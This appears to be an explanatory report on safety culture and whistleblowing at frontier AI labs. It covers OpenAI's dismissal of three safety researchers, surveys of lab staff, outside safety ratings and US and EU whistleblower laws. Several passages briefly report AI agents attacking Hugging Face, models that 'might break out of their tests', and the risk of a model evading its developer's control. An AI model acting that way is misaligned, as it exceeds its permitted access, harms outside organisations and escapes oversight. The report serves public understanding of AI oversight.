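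OpenAI said the three AI safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI added that each researcher had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It did not publish details of the violations.

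The researchers each described being given a different reason:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
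| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it |

The table relies on posts quoted by NPR and by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said he received nothing in writing.

According to reporting later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The company suspected that the researchers had leaked designs of its models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Redwood had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation and had permission to examine some internal records, so contact with its staff was not suspicious in itself.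 Disappearing messages are a common privacy precaution but would also hide a leak, and once deleted they can't show whether the researchers leaked anything.

OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, and a leaked design could help a careless rival. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports the company's claim that the three researchers had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. OpenAI cited safety to justify secrecy and punishment, while the researchers cited it to argue for openness.

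The researchers made their case in a letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on OpenAI's safety and mission. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the mission had been "central to our lives" and that they had followed the working norms of the time. They asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, bring outside auditors into the company and protect open debate. They also denied being the source of The Information's September story about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor.

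OpenAI replied that it agreed with these recommendations. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, which OpenAI gave to NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." If both statements are true, the two sides agreed about what safety required but disagreed about what the three had done, which outsiders can't settle without the evidence. Wang's stated reason had nothing to do with outside safety groups, which is consistent with OpenAI's account. But the researchers' suspicion is understandable, because there were no written reasons and the dismissals came soon after two of the three had helped to investigate the company's worst known incident.

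The dismissals could also discourage dissent even if OpenAI was right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if normal conduct can suddenly become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". A researcher who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may stop talking to METR. OpenAI could reduce that fear by explaining the rule with examples, without revealing any secrets.

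On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They asked the company to promise not to dismiss staff who shared safety information. They also asked it to keep its pause on work with its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

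The letter set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI has not published any answers, and no court, regulator or independent reviewer is known to have ruled on the dismissals by early December. The letter shows that the dispute had reached Congress, but it was written with no more access to the evidence than the public had.

### Staff fears in the autumn of 2026

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned publicly two days after news of the dismissals broke. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and this was no longer safe as its models became more capable. He argued that AI companies should copy nuclear power plants, which use several layers of protection so that one mistake can't cause a disaster.

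Robinson's criticism could hold even if nobody at OpenAI is greedy or afraid, because people who believe in the mission can still have bad habits, particularly if those habits made the company successful. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in research and testing, improving its monitoring and working more with outside testers. It had also cancelled the launch of a version of Astra that week because the model failed the company's own safety tests. This suggests its safeguards could stop a launch, but Robinson argued that a company should not depend on catching problems so late.

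*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in late November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some wanted to keep them for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees also said they feared that executives would put profit first or had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

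Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed training one recent model to improve security. OpenAI cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The article is good evidence of a serious internal debate, but it can't show what most employees think. The two labs have thousands of employees, and the sources included people outside both companies. Frightened people also had more reason than others to talk to a journalist. The sources may have stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, but even contented employees would want anonymity, since many companies forbid staff to discuss unreleased products.

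### Researchers with bargaining power

A small group of researchers can object at much less risk. Curi describes top scientists at OpenAI who openly criticised the company's political strategy and won concessions. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of these scientists had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

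An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that advances in the technology drove the company's policy positions. Executives also had political reasons to change those positions, since the public had become more hostile to AI and some regulation looked inevitable.

High pay seems to affect these researchers differently from an engineer waiting for her shares to vest. Rivals have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars, so they can afford to resign, and their employers know it. Their influence comes partly from the fact that the best of them are hard to replace. A data labeller or junior programme manager could believe in the mission just as strongly without having that influence.

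### Google and Timnit Gebru

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru in 2020 looks similar to later disputes at AI labs, although Google was not founded to prevent harm from AI. Gebru co-led a team that studied AI ethics. Managers told her to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for staying and asked who had reviewed the paper. She also emailed colleagues to criticise Google's treatment of women and minorities. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her.

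Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper had ignored relevant research and did not meet the company's standard for publication. About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust her departure had caused, and Google later changed how it reviewed sensitive research and handled senior employees' exits. In February 2021 it dismissed Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files outside the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

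Google employees had protested before. In 2018, thousands signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Employees evidently object on principle even at companies without a safety mission, and such companies can also dismiss critics over confidential information.

What company leaders said in these disputes shows a clearer difference:

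| Dispute | How leaders answered the concern itself | Main reason they gave for their decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google | Disputed the quality of her paper | Research standards and her conduct |
| Leike, OpenAI | Said he was right that more remained to do | None needed, since he resigned |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Disputed his description of its security | A leak |
| Monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI | Did not make the change, according to press reports | The launch schedule |
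| Coxon, Anthropic | Amodei agreed that the pace was too fast | None needed, since he resigned |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI | Agreed with their recommendations | Mishandled information |

Leaders who have warned that AI could kill everyone can't easily call an employee's fear of that absurd. They usually agree with critics in public, and any disagreement is then about the critic's conduct or the company's timetable. Critics therefore get a better hearing than Gebru did. But a lab can agree with a recommendation and still not follow it, and the mission seems to affect what leaders feel able to say more reliably than what they do.

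None of these cases contains good evidence that a manager told an employee to keep quiet for the sake of humanity. OpenAI came closest when it described secrecy as necessary for safety. But managers would be more likely to say this in private conversations, which rarely reach the press.

### Employees who never became a case

Public disputes are a poor guide to how many people stay silent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two labs each have 1,000 employees.

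| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees with a serious safety concern | 50 | 300 |
| Those who raise it inside | 45 | 30 |
| Those whose concern managers resolve | 40 | 5 |
| Those who go public | 2 | 2 |
| Those who never tell anyone | 5 | 270 |

At Lab A, 10% of the worried employees stay silent, compared with 90% at Lab B, but a journalist would find two critics at each lab and might conclude that they are equally open. Lab A could even look worse if its staff felt freer to talk to journalists, just as the better-run hospital units in Edmondson's research recorded more drug errors.

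The petition for a slower pace gives a rough idea of how many people will dissent together. Korbak and colleagues wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed it. That would be about a tenth of the company's 2025 workforce of roughly 4,000, and a smaller share if it has grown since. More than nine in ten employees had signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman. The count doesn't show whether the employees who did not sign the petition disagreed with it, never saw it or were afraid to sign. The 2023 letter also protected signers' jobs and shares, while a slowdown might reduce the value of both.

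The people who speak publicly are also in unusually secure positions. Leike could move to a rival, Coxon had shares from an earlier job, and Hubinger leads a field in which few people have his experience. An engineer whose visa depends on her employer, or who has just borrowed against her shares to buy a house, may share their fears but stay silent.

The cases provide the least information about employees who stay silent because they believe criticism would help a careless rival. These employees matter most to the worry about safety missions, but they do not resign, write open letters or call journalists. Amnesty's staff described that kind of silence only when outside reviewers interviewed them.

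## Surveys of AI lab staff and outside ratings of safety culture

Amnesty let reviewers survey its employees and interview people in confidence, which is how they learned why some staff kept quiet. No outsider seems to have had that kind of access to a frontier lab. The evidence on lab staff comes from people who volunteer information, press reports and the documents labs choose to publish.

In 2024, the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report on the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned by the US State Department and based on conversations with more than 200 people, including employees of frontier labs. Some of those employees said privately that they worried about the incentives behind their executives' decisions. The interviews couldn't show how many of their colleagues shared this worry.

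### What insiders told AIWI

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which had pressed labs to publish their speaking-up policies, ran an anonymous survey of lab employees in 2025. It sent a separate link for each company through its own network and later also called publicly for responses. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the early results in an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*.

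Fifty-five percent of respondents were unaware of the internal reporting policy their company claimed to have, or did not know where to find it. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether a risk was serious. More than 90% could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers, and every respondent doubted that the government would understand a concern or act on it.

Koch gave no percentage for trust in the companies' own channels. He paraphrased one respondent who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" from using them. The channels' structure also gave staff reason to distrust them. Transformer pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf.

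Koch also gave percentages without the number of respondents, which matters most for the unanimous result. If 20 randomly chosen employees all doubted the government, as many as 14% of the workforce could still have confidence in it, at the 95% level of certainty. With 100 respondents, the limit falls to about 3%. AIWI's respondents were not randomly chosen, so the real uncertainty is larger. The awareness figure is also old, because Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI expanded its own after the interview.

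The finding about judgement may be the most useful, because neither fear nor loyalty explains it. An employee who can't tell whether an odd test result matters may stay silent to avoid wasting people's time. Protecting her from dismissal won't help much, but giving her an expert to consult might.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had been in a similar position. In 2022 he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI as an outsider and concluded that the testing team was too small and the safeguards too weak. He consulted friends who worked on AI safety and took his concerns to a board member. OpenAI then removed him from the project. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT soon afterwards, he realised the company had better safeguards than it had been willing to tell him about. He still thinks he was right to raise the matter, but the company's secrecy had made the danger look worse to him than it was. AIWI now runs a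 service that lets insiders question independent experts without revealing confidential information, and Labenz, who donates to AIWI, believes it would have helped him.

### How volunteers can distort a survey

As an invented example, suppose 200 employees of a lab have had a serious safety concern and half of them never told anyone. A researcher invites all 200 to take an anonymous survey, and 25 respond.

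| | Silent employees who answer | Employees who spoke up who answer | Silence according to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent employees welcome a safe outlet | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 80% |
| Silent employees distrust the survey too | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20% |

The true figure is 50% in both cases, and the response rate is the same, so the researcher cannot use it to tell which error has occurred. Without assumptions about the 175 people who did not answer, the researcher can conclude from the first survey only that between 10% and 97.5% of the worried employees stayed silent. If 140 had answered, a response rate close to Amnesty's, and half of them had been silent, the range would narrow to between 35% and 65%.

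AIWI's survey could be wrong in either direction. An organisation that helps whistleblowers may attract unusually worried people, but the most frightened people may not trust any survey. AIWI's contacts also probably know more about whistleblowing than their colleagues do, so the share of lab staff who were unaware of their company's policy may have been higher than 55%.

A newer AIWI survey is open to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. To keep out impostors, AIWI tracks how respondents were recruited and asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI does not intend to compare companies, so the results may not show whether staff at Anthropic feel freer to speak than staff at Meta. AIWI says on the survey page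 that it collects no metadata, but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This inconsistency could deter the cautious employees it needs to hear from. AIWI was still recruiting in June 2026 and does not appear to have published its planned report.

### Six named whistleblowers and sixteen anonymous cases

AIWI has also reviewed more than 70 published whistleblowing cases and written up 22 of them. Six involve people who gave their names:

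- **Daniel Kokotajlo** refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which put about $2 million of equity at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth.
- **Frances Haugen** released documents showing that Facebook knew its products caused harm.
- **Jack Poulson** resigned from Google over a censored search engine that it was building for China.
- **Lukasz Krupski** reported safety problems at Tesla.
- **Shane Jones** warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures.
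- **Timnit Gebru** left Google after the dispute over her paper on language models.

All six raised their concerns inside the company before going outside it. Three have since founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company they criticised. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed.

AIWI found that the company changed something in every case. Complaints that achieve nothing are less likely to become well known, so this doesn't show that whistleblowing usually works. The cases also provide little evidence about safety missions, since only Kokotajlo's comes from a lab that has one.

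The other sixteen cases are anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI, though journalists watch OpenAI more closely than most companies. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure, but it chose the cases itself and did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts.

In February 2026, insiders revealed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories with internal records and work out which employees had seen the leaked information. A company has a legitimate interest in catching someone who sells its model designs, but the same tool could identify an employee who tells a reporter about a skipped safety test. Learning that the tool exists could therefore discourage staff from making further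 disclosures.

### How outsiders score speaking up

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) rated nine companies, using three indicators of whistleblowing protection. The first is how much of a company's whistleblowing policy outsiders can read. The second is the policy's quality, judged on 29 items in five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the reporting system and provisions specific to AI. The institute scored each item from 0 to 10 and gave a 0 wherever it found no information. The third is the company's reporting culture and its record of handling whistleblowers.

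Seven outside experts then graded each company's governance and accountability based on these indicators and the company's legal structure. They could weight the indicators as they liked.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed only safety frameworks, which are companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. It scored twelve of these plans on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% if a plan did not mention a practice to 100% if it was exemplary, and marked down vague wording such as "may consider". The risk governance score covers whether a company encourages people to speak up, along with audits, board oversight and who makes decisions.

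| Company | Quality of whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | Governance and accountability grade | Risk governance in safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | B | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | C− | 12% |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | C | 35% |
| Meta | 4.7 | D+ | 15% |
| xAI | 1.0 | F | 16% |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | D− | No framework |
| Mistral | 0.5 | F | No framework |
| DeepSeek | 0 | F | No framework |
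| Z.ai | 0 | F | No framework |

The other seven companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed ranged from 7% for Cohere to 38% for G42, an Emirati technology company.

The differences among the top three policies are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's Integrity Line lets anonymous employees exchange messages with its compliance team. Full marks on that point would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. A more informative result is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored zero on oversight of the reporting system, which includes staff training and measuring whether the system works. Meta scored 2 because it trains its employees.

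Google DeepMind scored well on its whistleblowing policy but only 12% on its framework because the two teams read different documents. The institute counted Google's code of conduct and DeepMind's answers to a questionnaire, while Stelling and colleagues read only the framework.

Neither team is neutral. AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality, so the Index does not independently confirm AIWI's views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share that concern. SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues worked, helped G42 write its framework, which came second on governance.

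### What documents miss

A company can get full marks for having an anonymous reporting line even if nobody uses it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a lab may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. They point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, although the company had promised in its framework to share such results.

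The institute's third indicator is meant to cover actual behaviour. Its standard for good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The NHS would just meet that threshold, since 71% of its staff say they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe care. The institute cites no such survey for any of the nine companies, so its experts had to rely on public disputes.

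Public disputes are uneven evidence of safety culture. The institute's entries for Google include a sales employee's whistleblowing claim, which a tribunal dismissed and which has little to do with safety at DeepMind. Its entries for OpenAI include the January 2026 dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotic feature for ChatGPT. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination. The institute found no incidents for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and the experts disagreed about whether that should count in a company's favour.

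The institute also treats a low number of leaks as a good sign, reasoning that a healthy company deals with problems internally. But leaks may also fall because a company has become better at catching leakers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

### From silence to unsafe models

Silence could make a lab less safe by delaying reports of faults. AIWI found that in three of the anonymous cases, all about military or government use of AI, staff raised concerns only after the contract or deployment was under way. Silence may not have caused the delay, because the staff may not have known about the plans any earlier. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that one frontier company's monitoring had been broken for three or four weeks after a major release. Outsiders could not see this, but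 Koch did not suggest that anyone had hidden it from managers or that it had led to harm.

Staff might also hold back when outside reviewers question them. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for protecting people who report risks to outside AI safety bodies, and gave Anthropic and Google full marks. A few months later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who says the dismissal concerned his contact with METR. This may have made OpenAI's staff more cautious.

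Reviewers also have reason to be cautious, because they need the company's permission to test its next model. Labenz recalls what he considered a "pretty overt threat" to METR's access during his own dispute with OpenAI, though he also credits the company with much better outside testing since. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Staff and reviewers do face pressure, but it is still only an inference that any of them has kept quiet about a danger because of it.

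The third link is the loss of experienced staff. If safety researchers leave because they can't speak freely or because nobody listens, fewer people remain who would recognise a dangerous result. AIWI notes that OpenAI disbanded two safety teams in less than two years and that xAI's safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025. Insiders said in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. Testers in an earlier six-month test had taken two months to find some dangerous capabilities, so a test lasting days could easily have missed them. These accounts show that safety work shrank, but they attribute this to management decisions and deadlines rather than to researchers leaving. Researchers who leave may continue their work elsewhere, as Jan Leike did at Anthropic.

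In the clearest failures at labs, staff did speak up. Two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the anonymous accounts that AIWI collected, xAI's safety team raised concerns internally about child sexual abuse material, and the company did not act. The evidence that ignoring warnings makes labs less safe is therefore stronger than the evidence that staff silence does, though silence also leaves fewer records.

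### Whether labs with safety missions score better

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest grades for governance and accountability. In grading, the institute's experts took into account whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have such structures because of their missions, so their higher grades may partly reflect the missions themselves rather than any effect on how freely people speak.

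A company's willingness to answer questions also affects its scores. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the institute's latest questionnaire, and Z.ai skipped the part about whistleblowing. These companies have the five lowest scores for policy quality. Some may have good internal rules, but the institute could hardly give them credit for rules they don't publish.

Meta is a more useful comparison because it answered the questions but has no similar safety mission. Its written policy is close to those of labs that tell their staff they are protecting humanity, and scored only about one point lower than Anthropic's. The experts criticised its conduct more, particularly its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams.

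The safety frameworks show no clear pattern either. Anthropic scored highest on risk governance, but G42 scored higher than OpenAI. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon all scored about twice as high as Google DeepMind. Large companies with experienced compliance departments may find it easier to write down who is responsible for what, whether or not they have a safety mission.

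## Whistleblower laws that cover AI lab staff

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but much of what worries lab staff is legal.

### Dangers that break no law

Most employees in the United States work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws are exceptions to this rule. Congress has mostly written them for one industry or one kind of wrongdoing at a time, and it has not passed one for AI.

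Suppose an engineer thinks her lab's test for bioweapons knowledge is too easy. If no law sets a standard for the test, she has no violation to report. The Right to Warn letter made this complaint in 2024.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use the Hugging Face attack to illustrate the problem in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who warned a government body beforehand that OpenAI's models might break out of their tests. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees.

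Voluntary commitments don't close this gap in whistleblower protection. In late September 2026, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that commits AI companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). An employee who revealed that a lab had ignored the accord would not be reporting a crime or a breach of regulations.

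### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 helps whistleblowers partly by making more conduct illegal. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so a large developer that skips a test promised in its framework breaks the law. These developers also may not make materially false statements about those risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a suspected breach of these rules to the government under California's general whistleblower law.

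The protection is narrower for dangers that break no law, covering only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but a product manager who happens to see an alarming result probably doesn't. LawAI thinks the courts may have to decide less clear cases, such as information security staff.

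The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
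- carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A researcher doesn't have to prove that a catastrophe will happen, but she must judge its size and cause. LawAI points out that a cyberattack of any size falls outside the statute's definition if a person directs it, and that a risk of 49 deaths seems to fall outside it too. The statute requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but sets no minimum probability, so a researcher who sees a 1% chance of disaster can't be sure she qualifies for protection.

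A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside safety organisations are not on the list.

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees. According to the text of the statute on FindLaw, the company must update the person who reported every month. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. These updates make it harder for a company to ignore a concern. An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she needs reasonable cause for her concern to be protected from retaliation. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have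 no claim under this section if the company identified and fired her.

An employee who alleges retaliation has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to act against her. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, said OpenAI fired him over his security memo, while OpenAI said it was over a leak. If he met his burden in a dispute like that, the company would have to prove that it would have fired him for the leak alone.

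The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation. A lawsuit by the employee could cost a large developer more, because she could claim damages and legal fees.

### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors and board members as well as all employees. Amendments in early September 2025 limited the protection for reports of catastrophic risk to staff in safety roles. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the reasons for the late amendments, and his office would not name the people involved.

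The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents technology whistleblowers, called the narrowing "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. That is an exaggeration, because the law requires reasonable cause, not proof. The San Francisco Public Press also overstates the law's limits when it lists employees as unprotected before harm occurs. The law uses its list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, to determine which employees are covered. Those employees can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt.

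The newspaper's comparison with other industries is a stronger criticism. Whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and cover reports of safety hazards much smaller than a catastrophe.

Encode, a youth-led AI policy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. Its vice president, Sunny Gandhi, argued that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that labs needed to protect their trade secrets. Wiener stressed that the law protects warnings about practices that may be legal.

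The argument about trade secrets is weaker than it looks, because SB 53 protects reports only to officials and people inside the company, and exempts reports to the attorney general from California's public records law. A contractor who used these routes would reveal nothing to a rival. Gandhi's worry about unfair use is more convincing, since a company might face more lawsuits from people it had dismissed for other reasons.

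In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack had not triggered any of the state's disclosure rules. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for signs that they might break through another organisation's security.

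The proposals Constantin describes could help whistleblowers, although they were not written about them. If the law had required monitoring, the two OpenAI employees who warned executives before the attack could have reported a violation to the state without having to show that the danger was catastrophic or that their jobs made them covered employees.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and relies on the state's general law to protect whistleblowers. That law protects employees and contractors who reasonably believe that a practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". A serious danger to one person can be enough. Staff must usually try to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions for emergencies.

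Illinois adopted a similar standard in January 2025, when it extended its general whistleblower law to people who believe in good faith that their employer is endangering the public. An engineer in New York or Chicago who warns about a danger that breaks no law may therefore be better protected than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco, where most of the work happens.

A federal law could remove this difference. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate with members of both parties in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide. It would protect them when they report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to regulators, law enforcement,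 members of Congress or people inside the company with the power to act. No contract could force employees into private arbitration, and those who won their cases would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to change several terms. They argue that its wording about an appropriate response would make an employee prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. An employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. The bill also does not cover violations of state law, although states have written most of the rules for frontier AI.

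The laws may also fail to compensate staff for lost equity. An employee who earned $300,000 a year and spent a year out of work would receive $600,000 in double back pay, less than the roughly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. A court could order other remedies, but Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as unsettled.

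The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version had become law by early December. The draft Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections but could override state laws on frontier developers, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. If it overrode SB 53's safety rules, Californian employees would have fewer violations to report.

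### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive protects employees, former staff, contractors, shareholders and people who work for suppliers. Once someone shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal, the employer must prove that it had a proper reason.

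The directive protects reports of breaches of law, but not reports of dangers that break no law. This limit matters less than it would in the United States because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who thinks her lab is ignoring a serious danger can therefore often report it as a breach.

Unlike SB 53, the directive can also protect staff who go public when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But most frontier lab staff work outside the EU. A researcher in San Francisco can report to the EU's AI Office, but EU law probably couldn't protect her job. British law covers Google DeepMind's London staff, and it can protect them if they report a risk to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

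### Securities law and listed labs

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its staff gained protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. Congress later extended the act to subsidiaries, which matters for Google DeepMind because its parent, Alphabet, is the listed company. Gitau and colleagues add that the Supreme Court has applied the act to employees of a listed company's contractors.

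A model can be dangerous without the company having committed fraud. Anthropic has already warned investors about human extinction in its prospectus, so an employee who reports that its models could be catastrophic may not be exposing anything the company hid. She would have a much stronger case if Anthropic had falsely told investors that it ran a safety test.

OpenAI's shares are not listed, but securities law still forbids the company from deceiving the investors who buy them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report securities violations to the SEC, including violations at private companies. If their information leads to penalties above $1 million, the SEC also pays them 10% to 30% of the money collected. But the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the act protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, so an OpenAI employee who suspects fraud and tells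 only her manager can't rely on that protection.

### Sending test results to an outside safety group

Suppose a safety researcher at a California lab finds that a new model can help design a biological weapon. Her managers plan to release it anyway. She sends the confidential test results to a nonprofit that studies AI risks, and the lab fires her.

| Law | If she sends the results to the nonprofit | If she sends them to a suitable government authority |
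|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not protected | Protected if she is a covered employee and reasonably believes the danger is catastrophic |
| California's general law | Not protected | Protected if she reasonably believes the lab has broken a law |
| New York's general law, if she worked there | Not protected | Protected if she reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific, and has normally tried a supervisor first |
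| Sarbanes-Oxley | Not protected | Protected if the lab is listed and she reasonably believes it has defrauded shareholders |
| EU directive, if she worked there | Unsettled | Protected if she reasonably believes the lab has breached the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if it passed | Not protected | Protected if she reasonably believes the lab has failed to respond properly to the danger |

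So her protection depends more on whom she tells than on how dangerous the model is. The nonprofit might understand the results far better than a state lawyer would, but only the lawyer is on California's list. In the EU, her protection could depend on whether a court treated a private message to one organisation as a public disclosure, and on whether she had tried the authorities first.

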